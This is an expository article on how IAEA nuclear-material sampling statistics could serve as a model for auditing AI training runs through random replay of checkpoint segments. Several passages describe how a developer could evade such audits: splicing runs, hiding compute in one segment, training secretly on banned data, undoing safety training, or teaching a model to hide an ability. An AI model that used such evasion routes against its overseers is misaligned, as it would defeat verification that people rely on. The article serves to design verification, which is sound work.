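# IAEA sampling methods as a model for auditing AI training runs

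## How nuclear material accounting and training-run audits work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. These checks, called safeguards, centre on a kind of audit. A state reports what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then visit, pick some of the containers at random and measure what is inside. IAEA inspectors have worked in the field since 1962. Since 2023, researchers who study possible international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed a similar audit for the training of large AI models. The developer would report how it trained a model, and an inspector would pick stretches of the computation at random and repeat them.

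### Why states declare their material

The same technology can produce reactor fuel and bomb material. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuge plants raise that share. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that the same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or, if run longer and in a different configuration, for a weapon. Plutonium can also be used in a weapon. It forms in a reactor when some of the uranium in the core absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. A state that wants nuclear power therefore ends up with much of what it would need for a bomb, and the existence of a plant does not show whether it is meant for power or weapons.

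Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, they keep the right to develop nuclear energy (IAEA, 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). States report the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory, and inspectors regularly test those accounts by measuring on site, checking the layout of facilities and monitoring with cameras and seals (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

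The duty to declare makes the inspectors' job much smaller, because they can test a list of specific claims instead of working out from scratch how much uranium a country owns. But a sample drawn from that list cannot include anything missing from it, so finding a hidden facility requires different methods.

### One inspection, from the list to the conclusion

A plant that makes reactor fuel receives uranium in cylinders as a fluorine compound, turns it into oxide powder and stores the powder in drums, then presses it into pellets and loads the pellets into fuel rods. The operator keeps a ledger of everything that enters and leaves, which gives the amount of uranium the plant should contain at any time. About once a year, the operator takes stock by counting and measuring what is actually there, and lists the identity, location and declared content of each cylinder, drum and fuel assembly.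 The IAEA times its main inspection to coincide with the stocktaking or follow soon after, and inspectors start from this list. An *item* is one unit on the list that an inspector can select.

Inspectors start with the paperwork. Part F of the IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) separates the checks that cover everything from those that rely on a sample. Inspectors normally go through all the subtotals, look for errors in how the operator combined them, and compare the plant's records with the state's reports to the IAEA. Tracing the figure for a single drum back to its original weighing takes longer than checking arithmetic, so inspectors do that only for selected items.

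Next, the inspector sorts the items into strata. A *stratum* is a group of items with similar physical and chemical characteristics, whose declared values the operator obtained by the same accounting method. Drums of oxide powder form one stratum and finished fuel assemblies another. Sorting lets the inspector use one measurement method and one sample-size calculation for each stratum.

Within each stratum, the inspector selects items at random with equal probability. The 1982 manual explains how to do this with random number tables, pocket calculators and computers. The sample size depends on how much missing material the inspection must be able to detect and the desired probability of detecting it. Seals and cameras guard against movement of the stock in the meantime. Without them, the operator could present the same full drum twice or move material into a drum after the inspector selected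 it.

Then the inspector finds the selected items and measures them. Some tests are crude, such as one in the manual where the inspector tips a container to feel whether it weighs roughly what the operator recorded. Others use instruments that measure the gamma rays or neutrons the material gives off, with no need to open the container. For the most accurate result, the inspector weighs the item, takes a small sample and sends it for chemical analysis, for instance to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria.

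Each measured value goes next to the declared one. The IAEA works with the relative difference:

(operator's value − inspector's value) / operator's value

If the operator declares 20.00 kg in a drum and the inspector measures 19.96 kg, the relative difference is 0.2 per cent. Two honest measurements of the same drum rarely agree exactly, so the inspector has to determine whether measurement error could explain the difference. If the difference is too large for that, the item is classed as a *defect*. A gross defect is missing all or most of the declared material, a partial defect is missing some fraction of it, and a bias defect is missing only a little, which matters when the operator has removed a little from many items.

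The IAEA manual counts a single defect as a detection because this rule keeps the sample as small as possible. A detection does not prove wrongdoing, since people sometimes copy numbers incorrectly. The usual next step is to calculate how far the discrepancy shifts the plant's overall balance. Inspectors may also examine more items or give the operator a chance to correct the records before another visit. Afterwards, the IAEA sends the state a statement of its results and a statement of its conclusions.

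If inspectors find no defects in a sample, they can conclude that they would probably have found at least one if the amount they were looking for had been missing from the stratum. Some drums may still not be full. The probability of finding a defect depends on what one assumes about the operator. Under the manual, mistakes may well be innocent, but whoever plans an inspection must assume that the operator falsified the data on purpose and in the way that was hardest to find. An audit of AI training meant to bind rival governments would need the same assumption.

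### Two uses of a measurement

Inspectors can sample in two ways. In *attribute sampling*, they judge each selected item to be defective or not, and the analysis uses only those judgments. In *variables sampling*, they measure each selected item and combine the differences from the declared values in one statistical test.

The IAEA manual explicitly distinguishes attribute sampling from variables sampling by how the inspector uses a measurement, not by how precise it is. Tipping a drum can only show whether it passes or fails. A very accurate weighing can be used the same way, if the inspector notes that the drum is within its limits and discards the measured weight. The IAEA calls this hybrid "variables sampling in the attribute mode".

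Suppose an operator declares that each of 100 drums contains 20 kg, but has removed 0.1 kg from every one, 10 kg in total. The operator's and inspector's combined measurement errors randomly scatter the differences between declared and measured content by about 0.2 kg. An inspector who measures 25 drums and checks each one separately for a defect will probably pass nearly all of them, because the scatter hides a 0.1 kg loss. An inspector who averages the same 25 differences finds a shortfall near 0.1 kg with an uncertainty of only 0.04 kg (0.2 divided by the square root of 25), which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a scale that always reads slightly low would produce the same pattern even if nothing had been removed.

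### A training run as a list of items

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and improves them in steps. At each step, the computers take a batch of training data, calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on that batch, and adjust all the weights to reduce the error. The rule for adjusting the weights is called the optimizer. It often keeps running averages from earlier steps, which are called the optimizer state. A large run takes thousands or millions of steps and uses hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

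During training, developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of everything needed to resume from a given step, including the weights and the optimizer state. The stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints is a *segment*. A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 1,000 segments. The *training log* is the developer's record of the whole run. It contains the code, the settings (including random seeds), the data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints. Shavit calls it a training transcript.

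With such a log an inspector can *replay* a segment. The inspector loads the checkpoint at its start, feeds in the recorded batches in the recorded order, runs the same number of steps and compares the resulting weights W′ with the weights W that the developer recorded. The segment passes if the distance between the two is small enough:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

The threshold ε is the *tolerance*. It has to be larger than zero because hardware noise makes even two honest repetitions diverge.

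Inspectors would replay only a sample of a training run, mainly because a full replay, as Shavit notes, takes as much computation as the run itself. The inspector would need a machine on the scale of the developer's and would have to repeat all the work for every run. Replaying ten segments out of 1,000 takes one per cent of the run's computation. That difference may decide whether any developer agrees to be audited, since Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of one per cent far more readily than one of 20 per cent. Sampling does not resolve developers' reluctance to show their data and weights to an inspector. For that, Shavit proposes running the replay on a separate cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.

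*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the integrity of deep learning in research, works out the procedure in detail. For each segment, the scientist records the starting checkpoint, the list of batches and the final weights. After each pass through the data, the scientist publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of these records. A random draw made only after publication selects the segments that the verifier will replay. Because checkpoints of a large model can take up terabytes, *SciCheck* lets the scientist delete the records of segments that were not drawn. The verifier divides the distance between the replayed and recorded weights by the distance that the weights travelled during the segment, much as the IAEA divides the difference in kilograms by the declared content.

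In the terms of the 1982 manual, a replay with a fixed tolerance is variables sampling in the attribute mode. The replay produces a number, which may be very precise, but the inspector records only a pass or a fail. It is less clear than with drums of nuclear material whether the inspector could also use the numbers themselves, because kilograms missing from 25 drums add up to a meaningful total, while there is no obvious way to add up deviations in billions of weights from 25 different places in a run.

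Segments also differ from drums in that each one starts where the previous one ended, whereas a drum's contents don't depend on the drum beside it. A replay confirms that a segment's recorded end follows from its recorded start, but not how that start was produced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses how a developer could exploit this by joining pieces of different runs and presenting them as one. Only the few joins would be false, and a random sample would probably miss them. The paper proposes running tests that need little compute on every segment and replaying only a few, because replay needs much more. IAEA inspectors similarly check every subtotal but measure only some of the drums.

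### Where the comparison comes from

Shavit, then at Harvard, and Baker, then at Stanford, wrote their 2023 papers at the same time, and each cites the other. Researchers had already used nuclear arms control as a case study for AI governance, but Baker found no work that looked closely at its verification. He reviewed the record of three families of treaties (non-proliferation, American and Soviet or Russian arms limits, and test bans) and was cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. Shavit's technical design includes random inspections of chips and the replay of selected segments of training runs.

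Shavit took the replay from proof-of-learning, not from nuclear inspection. Jia and colleagues published proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way for a model's owner to prove they had trained it. Jia and colleagues used a rule of thumb to choose which segments to check, and later researchers found ways to fake a log that would pass. The comparison therefore combines an institution from nuclear inspection with a measurement from machine learning, and the IAEA's statistics may not fit that measurement.

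Several proposals have since built on the combination. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting". A data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, a verifier replays part of the declared work in a facility both sides trust, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues treat declared and undeclared computing as separate problems and, for declared training, suggest replay between randomly sampled pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists among its methods workload declarations by the operators of chip clusters and reruns, coordinated by a central technical body, to confirm those declarations. It also cites the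 IAEA's more than 23,000 seals as a precedent, and it requires chips to be switched off where the available methods cannot give enough assurance.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven of them provide for on-site inspectors like the IAEA's, but only three provide for rerunning declared workloads, which would give the inspectors something to measure.

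That imbalance gives weight to an objection in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The paper describes the IAEA as the model cited most often in writing on international AI governance, and argues that the agency's accountability rests on physical quantities because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. An "IAEA for AI" without equivalent quantities would copy the institution but lack the measurements it relies on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes the IAEA as a frequent point of reference, and adds that physical inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Replay is the most direct answer to the first objection because it turns a claim about a training run into something an inspector can measure and compare with a declared value, though it is an open question whether it measures well enough.

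The table pairs the parts of a nuclear inspection with their proposed counterparts in a training-run audit. Each pairing is a hypothesis, and some are much less certain than others.

| Nuclear inspection | Proposed counterpart in a training run (hypothesis) |
|---|---|
| Itemised inventory list | Training log |
| Item, such as a drum or fuel assembly | Segment between two checkpoints |
| Stratum of similar items | Segments with the same code, hardware and type of training |
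| Weighing or assay of a selected item | Replay of a selected segment |
| Difference between operator's and inspector's values | Distance between recorded and replayed weights |
| Allowance for measurement error | Tolerance |
| Amount of missing material to detect | Amount of falsified training to detect |
| Seals and cameras that hold the stock still | Cryptographic commitment to the log before selection |
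| Material unaccounted for: the gap between the books and the operator's stocktaking | Chip-hours that the declared workloads do not explain |
| Undeclared facility | Undeclared training run or data centre |

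## How much must be missing before it counts

Before an inspector can work out how many drums to measure, or how many segments to replay, someone has to choose two numbers. The *goal quantity*, M, is the amount of missing material that the inspection should be able to detect. The *detection probability*, 1 − β, is the chance that the inspection finds at least one defect if that much is missing, and β is the chance that it finds none. These choices can't be derived from statistics, because they depend on how large a loss would matter and how often the parties could tolerate failing to detect it. The IAEA settled most of this for nuclear material in the 1970s, but the question is still open for training runs, and under some rules it is doubtful that a goal quantity exists.

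### Eight kilograms and one month

The IAEA's unit is the *significant quantity* (SQ), the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, the SQ is 8 kg. For uranium, the IAEA counts only the uranium-235, and the SQ is 25 kg of it in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) or 75 kg in low-enriched uranium. These figures allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and machining, and they are not the same as critical masses, the amounts that sustain a chain reaction. States are not allowed to divert amounts smaller than an SQ either.

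The figure for low-enriched uranium is higher because the state would still have to enrich it, which wastes some of the uranium-235. The amount wasted depends on the starting enrichment. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calculated that 375 kg of uranium at the 20 per cent boundary, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, would yield about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or three SQs of highly enriched uranium. One SQ can therefore represent quite different fractions of a bomb.

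The numbers come from an advisory group of safeguards experts. Cochran recounts that in 1977 the group proposed values for the SQ, detection time, detection probability and false alarm probability, and described them as provisional guidelines for planning. The SQs have not changed since.

The IAEA bases the time allowed for detection on the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its estimates assume the worst case, in which the state has already built the workshops, practised with substitute metal and tested everything in the weapon except the nuclear core. The table lists these estimates beside the timeliness goals that the IAEA (2014) described to its Board of Governors.

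| Diverted material | SQ | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

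An operator could take 8 kg in one night or 20 grams a day for a year. The inspection goal for a plant therefore has two parts. Inspectors should be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a total of one SQ between stocktakings. They also visit in between, often enough to catch an SQ that disappears all at once.

Cochran accepts the 7–10 day figure for metal. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The one-month goal puzzles him because a state could finish its components about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline. He also thinks a month is far too short for diplomacy to stop a state that inspectors have caught. He adds that tight budgets and reluctant governments keep actual inspections less frequent than the goals require.

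### How sure the inspector has to be

The IAEA's planning rules use three detection probabilities: low (20 per cent), medium (50 per cent) and high (90 per cent). The choice depends on the material and the purpose of the visit, with higher probabilities for material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. These values don't come from a formula. They are meant to deter, and the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", although it expects better detection to deter more.

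From the late 1980s, a rulebook called the Safeguards Criteria set how often and how intensively inspectors checked each type of facility. It was based on the assumption that any state might have the hidden workshops it needed, so each type of facility faced the same checks everywhere. This was even-handed, but the IAEA came to think it made staff focus more on completing the listed activities than on whether those activities would catch anyone.

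The IAEA now plans for each state as a whole. Its analysts map the routes by which the state could obtain weapon material, decide which steps matter most, and set a *performance target* for each. A target might be a required probability of detecting diversion of one SQ within a set period. If the IAEA has found no sign of hidden nuclear activity in a state, it can accept a lower detection probability for spent fuel, or a longer delay before detection. In 2014 the old Criteria were still the main basis for inspecting declared plants in other states.

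A standard that varies by state invites complaints of favouritism. In *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level*, three American officials, Goodman, Adams and Lockwood (2019), argue that well-defined targets would reduce those complaints, provided the targets measure how effective the inspections are. A probability can measure this for declared material. Effectiveness is harder to measure for hidden activities because there is no list to sample from. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* reports that targets for these activities would probably specify how often analysts and inspectors look for them.

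Rival governments auditing each other's training runs would face the same choice. I expect they would insist on uniform probabilities at first, because neither would accept being the less trusted party.

### The case that 8 kg is too much

The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20 kilotons of TNT. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, estimated that the same 1945 design would still produce about one kiloton with a 3 kg core, and that a more advanced design could do so with 1 kg. American designers had tested devices with 1 to 2 kg as early as 1951. Cochran and Paine, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut the SQs to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They also pointed out that a state can collect material from several plants,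 so the amount inspectors look for should be well below what one bomb needs.

Other experts wanted a smaller cut or none. According to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025), the physicist Richard Garwin suggested lowering the plutonium figure to 4 kg, the value the US Department of Energy uses, or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, opposed a lower standard because he doubted that terrorists could match sophisticated designers. That is a weak defence of the SQ, since IAEA safeguards are meant to detect diversion by states.

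The IAEA hardly disputed the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, said the agency had known for some time that the figures were too high, and explained, "We are in the hands of our member states." He thought lower thresholds could easily double the $68 million that inspections cost each year. In its written reply to Cochran and Paine, the agency also cited cost, the available weapons technology and the isotopic make-up of the material. It added that an inspection has some chance of detecting a loss of any size. In 2021 another spokesman similarly said in Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal* that the agency's measures can detect in time the diversion of less than one SQ.

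That last argument is correct but limited. Suppose inspectors measure a quarter of the cans in a large store, where each can should hold 1 kg of plutonium. If eight cans are empty, the chance that inspectors measure none of them is about 0.75⁸, or 10 per cent, so they meet a 90 per cent detection target for 8 kg. The detection probability falls to 68 per cent if four cans are empty and 25 per cent if only one is. A state that could build a weapon from a single can would therefore probably escape detection. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding that one empty can, inspectors would have to measure nine cans in ten.

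Smaller SQs would also require more frequent inspections. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would make them about twice as frequent. At some plants, more money alone may not be enough, because plutonium can't be measured precisely. Cochran and Paine describe a fuel plant where 15 kg of plutonium a year sticks inside the equipment, and the operator can measure that residue only to within 10 per cent. The uncertainty therefore grows by 1.5 kg a year. It takes about five years to approach an SQ of 8 kg, but would pass an SQ of 1 kg within the first year. Cochran and Paine conclude that the plant should shut down for cleaning much sooner, though its owner would more likely object that the SQ is too small. The 8 kg figure is a compromise between what a bomb needs and what inspectors can measure and governments will pay for.

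### What would be missing from a training run

For a training run, the goal quantity depends on what the agreement forbids. A cap on total compute is the easiest case. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. If an agreement caps each run at 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer declares a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 1,000 equal segments, the developer must have hidden more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to break the cap. That amount is a natural value for M. A defect is a segment in which the developer did more computation than the log records. Hidden computation adds up as kilograms of nuclear material do, so ten hidden lots of 10²³ FLOP make 10²⁴, wherever in the run they occurred.

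Unlike a can, a segment has no limit on how much can be missing from it. A can that should hold 1 kg cannot be short by more than 1 kg, so an operator who wants 8 kg must tamper with at least eight cans and risk discovery on each. A developer could put the whole 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP into a single defective segment by logging 100 steps where it really ran 25,100.

Counting by chip restores the ceiling, because each chip can do only a limited amount of work in a day. Shavit calculates that a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. The IAEA's method therefore transfers well to a compute cap if the inspector audits chip-hours and uses replay to confirm what the declared hours were for. The objection about several plants also applies, since several firms could each lend a few chips to one forbidden run. Shavit's answer is to treat all the chips in the world as one stock,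 which takes many more samples.

The IAEA's approach is much harder to apply to a ban on certain data. Suppose the agreement forbids training on code that exploits security flaws, and a developer secretly uses 20,000 such documents but lists harmless ones in the log. If each step processes 1,000 documents, the violation takes 20 of the run's 100,000 steps and fits inside one of its 1,000 segments. An inspector who replays ten segments has a 1 per cent chance of picking the right one, and would have to replay 900 for a 90 per cent chance.

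The number of banned documents is a poor measure of harm. Doubling it may not make a model twice as dangerous, since the first few thousand documents may account for most of the danger. The equivalent of an SQ would be the smallest set of documents that gives a model the forbidden ability. Its size would differ between kinds of data, and probably between models, since a capable model may need fewer examples. Shavit acknowledges that people could do substantial harm by fine-tuning an existing large model (training it a little further on a narrow set of data), and that his framework does not cover such small-scale training.

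Inspectors could instead search the entire recorded data set for banned material and test the finished model for the banned ability. The search works only if the record is accurate, and the test works only if the developer has not taught the model to hide that ability. Sampling becomes useful again if the rule limits a proportion. Shavit mentions one such proportion, the fraction of training steps that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Under a limit on that fraction, defects would add up, and an inspector could set M as a percentage of the run.

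The third kind of rule requires a procedure, such as filtering every batch of data or giving a model safety training before release. With filtering, a defect is a segment in which the developer skipped the filter, and an agreement could set M at, say, 5 per cent of segments. Safety training is usually a separate stage near the end, and half of it need not provide half the protection, so there is no sensible value for M. But the inspector knows where the stage should be in the log and, if it is short enough, can replay all of it instead of sampling. A developer might still undo the safety training with a few more steps afterwards, so the inspector would also have to confirm that the released weights are the ones that came out of the required stage.

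### Why Shavit's guarantee starts at 2H

Shavit comes closest to working out a goal quantity for training. He defines H as the number of FLOP above which a run counts as large and the rules apply to it. In his design, chips save copies of the weights in their memory at random times, and inspectors later check a sample of chips for copies from a forbidden run.

A copy from the first H operations is not evidence of a violation, because the developer could lawfully have stopped there. Only later copies count as evidence, and a run that ends just past H leaves hardly any. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least 2H operations, which leave copies from at least H operations past the threshold.

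The detection probability rises gradually between H and 2H, much as it does with the cans of plutonium. Suppose inspectors sample enough chips to have a 90 per cent chance (the value Shavit uses in his examples) of catching a run of 2H, and the number of incriminating chips is proportional to the excess over H. They would then catch a run of 1.5H about 68 per cent of the time and a run of 1.1H about 21 per cent of the time.

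Shavit offers two defences of this gap. He argues first that a regulator can set H at half the level that causes concern, so that the guarantee begins at that level. However, the rules would then also cover runs half as large, including many that nobody worries about. He also argues that a model's error falls at best logarithmically as compute grows, so exceeding the limit by less than a factor of two may gain a developer little. This is less convincing, because average error is a poor guide to particular abilities, and Shavit notes that such scaling laws cannot yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do.

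Lowering H requires more inspections, as lowering the SQ does. Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 chips, catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP takes 771 chip inspections a year. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used about a thirtieth of that compute, and catching a run of its size takes 24,300 inspections a year.

Inspectors have less time to act than in the nuclear case. A state that diverts plutonium still has to convert it into a bomb, which gives inspectors a chance to intervene. A finished model needs no such conversion, and Shavit warns that its owner can copy the weights without anyone noticing. His examples assume detection within 30 days of the end of a run, which may be too late to stop the model from spreading. He suggests setting the threshold at a fraction of H and sampling continuously. With a threshold of H/4, the guarantee would begin at H/2, when a run had used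 half the permitted computing.

### A threshold that loses its meaning

An SQ depends on the fixed physics of plutonium and uranium and on the skill of weapon designers, which changes over time. Cochran and Paine essentially argue that the IAEA ignored design improvements that American laboratories had made by 1951. A compute threshold depends far more on skill. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed number of FLOP produces more capability over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a fixed threshold would be eight times too high after three years, the same factor by which Cochran and Paine think the plutonium SQ is too high.

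Existing thresholds also differ widely. The European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's frontier-model law, enacted in September 2025, uses 10²⁶. The 2025 draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence would forbid training runs above 10²⁴. The first two thresholds trigger duties for developers and the third is a prohibition, which explains part of the spread. Still, no physical constant determines which threshold is right. Scher and Thiergart write that the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and Baker and colleagues caution that proving a run stayed below a limit does not show that the limit serves its purpose.

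Lawmakers can plan for this. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and the draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient training as well as training itself. But each reduction in the threshold makes verification more expensive. Shavit expects that catching models of the same capability will take more chip inspections as algorithms improve and individual chips get faster. He hopes that the most worrying runs will remain the very largest, which take few samples to find. If older capabilities stay dangerous as they become cheaper to train, the parties will have to keep lowering H and paying for more inspections. The governments that oversee the IAEA have declined to lower the equivalent threshold for plutonium since 1977.

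## How many items to check for large falsifications

Once the parties have agreed on a goal quantity M and a tolerable chance β of missing a theft of that size, probability theory gives the sample size. If an operator steals M kilograms from a store of similar containers and leaves the records unchanged, each container tampered with gives the inspector another chance to find the theft. The IAEA manual therefore assumes that the operator tampers with as few containers as possible and empties each one completely. If each container holds x kilograms, the operator has to empty D = M/x of them, rounded up. Even a crude test exposes an empty container, so the theft stays hidden only if the inspector selects none of the D.

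### The chance of missing every empty container

Suppose a store has ten containers, two of them empty, and the inspector opens three at random. The first is full with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are full, and if the second is also full, six of the remaining eight are. The probability that all three are full and the inspector detects nothing is therefore 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47 per cent.

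The operator can calculate the same probability from the seven of the ten containers that the inspector leaves closed. The first empty container is among those seven with probability 7/10 and, if it is, the second is among the other six with probability 6/9. The inspector therefore misses both with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or 47 per cent.

With N containers, D of them empty, and a sample of n, the chance of missing all the empty ones is

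C(N − D, n) / C(N, n) = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric probability. The left side is the share of all possible samples that contain only full containers. The right side has one factor for each empty container, as in the operator's version of the sum.

Finding the exact n takes trial and error. But the first factor on the right is the largest, so the whole product can't exceed (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this simpler expression equal to β and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula for attribute sampling:

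n = N(1 − β^(1/D)) = N(1 − β^(x/M))

The inspector rounds the result up. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) uses the same inequality to show that the formula never gives too small a sample, because the true chance of a miss is always equal to or lower than the simplified estimate.

The manual works through two examples with β at 5 per cent. In the first, a fuel plant holds 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the goal quantity is 1,500 kg. To divert that much, the operator would have to empty 75 containers. The formula gives 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) = 469.87, so the inspector checks 470. In the second, a plant that makes fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides holds 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium each. The goal quantity is 8 kg, so M/x is 21.3, and the formula gives 47.16, which rounds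 up to 48 containers.

The second store needs far fewer measurements than the first, but they cover 13 per cent of its containers instead of 4 per cent. The share depends only on β and on how many containers the operator has to empty. The operator has to empty 75 containers in the first store but only twenty-odd in the second, so inspectors have to check a larger share of the second to have the same chance of finding an empty one.

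The manual also gives a closer approximation. The exact product contains the falling numbers N, N − 1, N − 2 and so on, and the simple formula replaces all of them by N. The closer version uses the middle of the range instead:

n = (1 − β^(x/M)) × (N − (M/x − 1)/2)

For the two examples this gives 469 and 46. An exact calculation gives 469 and 45, if the operator in the second case empties 22 whole containers to reach 8 kg. Krieger and Burr, both then at the IAEA, compared the two methods for the cases that matter for safeguards in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. They found that the exact sample was either the same size as the IAEA's or one to three items smaller. They think the exact calculation is worth the extra trouble when samples are expensive.

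The simple formula is least accurate when the operator has to empty most of the store. For ten containers of 1 kg and a goal of 8 kg, the formula gives a sample of four. But emptying eight containers would leave only two full, so any sample of three must include an empty one, and even a sample of two would miss with a probability of only 2 per cent. The formula therefore gives a larger sample than necessary, and the manual caps it at N − M/x + 1, the number at which detection becomes certain.

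### Stealing a little from each stratum

Real plants have several strata, and the manual shows that an operator gains nothing by taking part of the total from each. This holds even though the chance of noticing a smaller theft from any one stratum is lower than planned, because the inspector sizes the sample there to detect the whole of M.

Suppose the operator takes M₁ kilograms from the first stratum, M₂ from the second and so on, adding up to M. In stratum k this means emptying Mₖ/xₖ items, and the chance that the inspector misses all of them is

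βₖ = (1 − nₖ/Nₖ)^(Mₖ/xₖ)

The inspector chose nₖ with the attribute formula, which makes 1 − nₖ/Nₖ equal to β^(xₖ/M). Put that into the line above and the content per item, xₖ, cancels:

βₖ = β^(Mₖ/M)

The theft stays hidden only if the inspector misses it in every stratum. The chance of that is the product of the chances of missing it in each stratum, β^(Mₖ/M). Since the Mₖ add up to M, the exponents add up to 1 and the product is β.

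Each stolen kilogram multiplies the operator's chance of escaping detection by β^(1/M), whichever stratum it comes from, so no stratum is safer to steal from than another. With M at 1,500 kg and β at 5 per cent, that factor is 0.998, which means each kilogram reduces the remaining chance by 0.2 per cent.

The manual checks this on a fuel plant with seven strata. The table shows the sample in each stratum and three ways of stealing 1,500 kg.

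| Stratum | Items | Uranium per item (kg) | Sample | Theft A (kg) | Theft B (kg) | Theft C (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 600 | 400 | 760 |
| 2 | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 600 | 1,000 | 220 |
| 3 | 2,770 | 0.43 | 3 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| 5 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
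| Chance of missing it all | | | | 0.0443 | 0.0494 | 0.0430 |

In theft B the inspector has a 45 per cent chance of missing the loss from stratum 1 and an 81 per cent chance of missing the loss from stratum 6, but only a 4.94 per cent chance of missing the loss in every stratum. The overall chance of missing each theft is slightly below 5 per cent because the inspector rounds each sample up. Rounding has the most effect on small samples. For stratum 3, the formula gives 2.4 items and the inspector takes three. Theft B is closest to 5 per cent because it comes almost entirely from the two big strata, where rounding adds very little.

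The manual reaches nearly the same samples by a different route. It treats the inspection as a game in which the operator picks the theft that is hardest to find and the inspector picks the samples that make this worst case as unlikely as possible to succeed. When M is small compared with the plant's total stock, the solution is approximately

nₖ = Nₖxₖ × ln(1/β) / M

so each stratum gets a sample in proportion to the kilograms it holds. For the two largest strata in the example the game gives 479 and 477 items, against 470 and 475 from the attribute formula. The agreement is reassuring, because the attribute formula starts from a crude assumption (that the whole theft happens in one stratum) and the game allows for any split. The manual also finds that differences in the cost of measuring items in different strata don't change the answer once M and β are fixed. An inspector who saved money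 by checking fewer of the expensive items would make those items safer to steal from.

Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, considers it valuable that the detection probability does not depend on how the operator spreads the theft, and keeps this property in a formula for smaller samples. Reducing the samples too far can lose it. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond with two classes of spent fuel, one with 1.5 kg of plutonium per assembly and the other with 3 kg. For each class, they found the smallest sample that would detect the loss of 8 kg from that class alone with 90 per cent probability. If the operator instead took 2 kg from the first class and 6 kg from the second, the detection probability was only 88.1 per cent.

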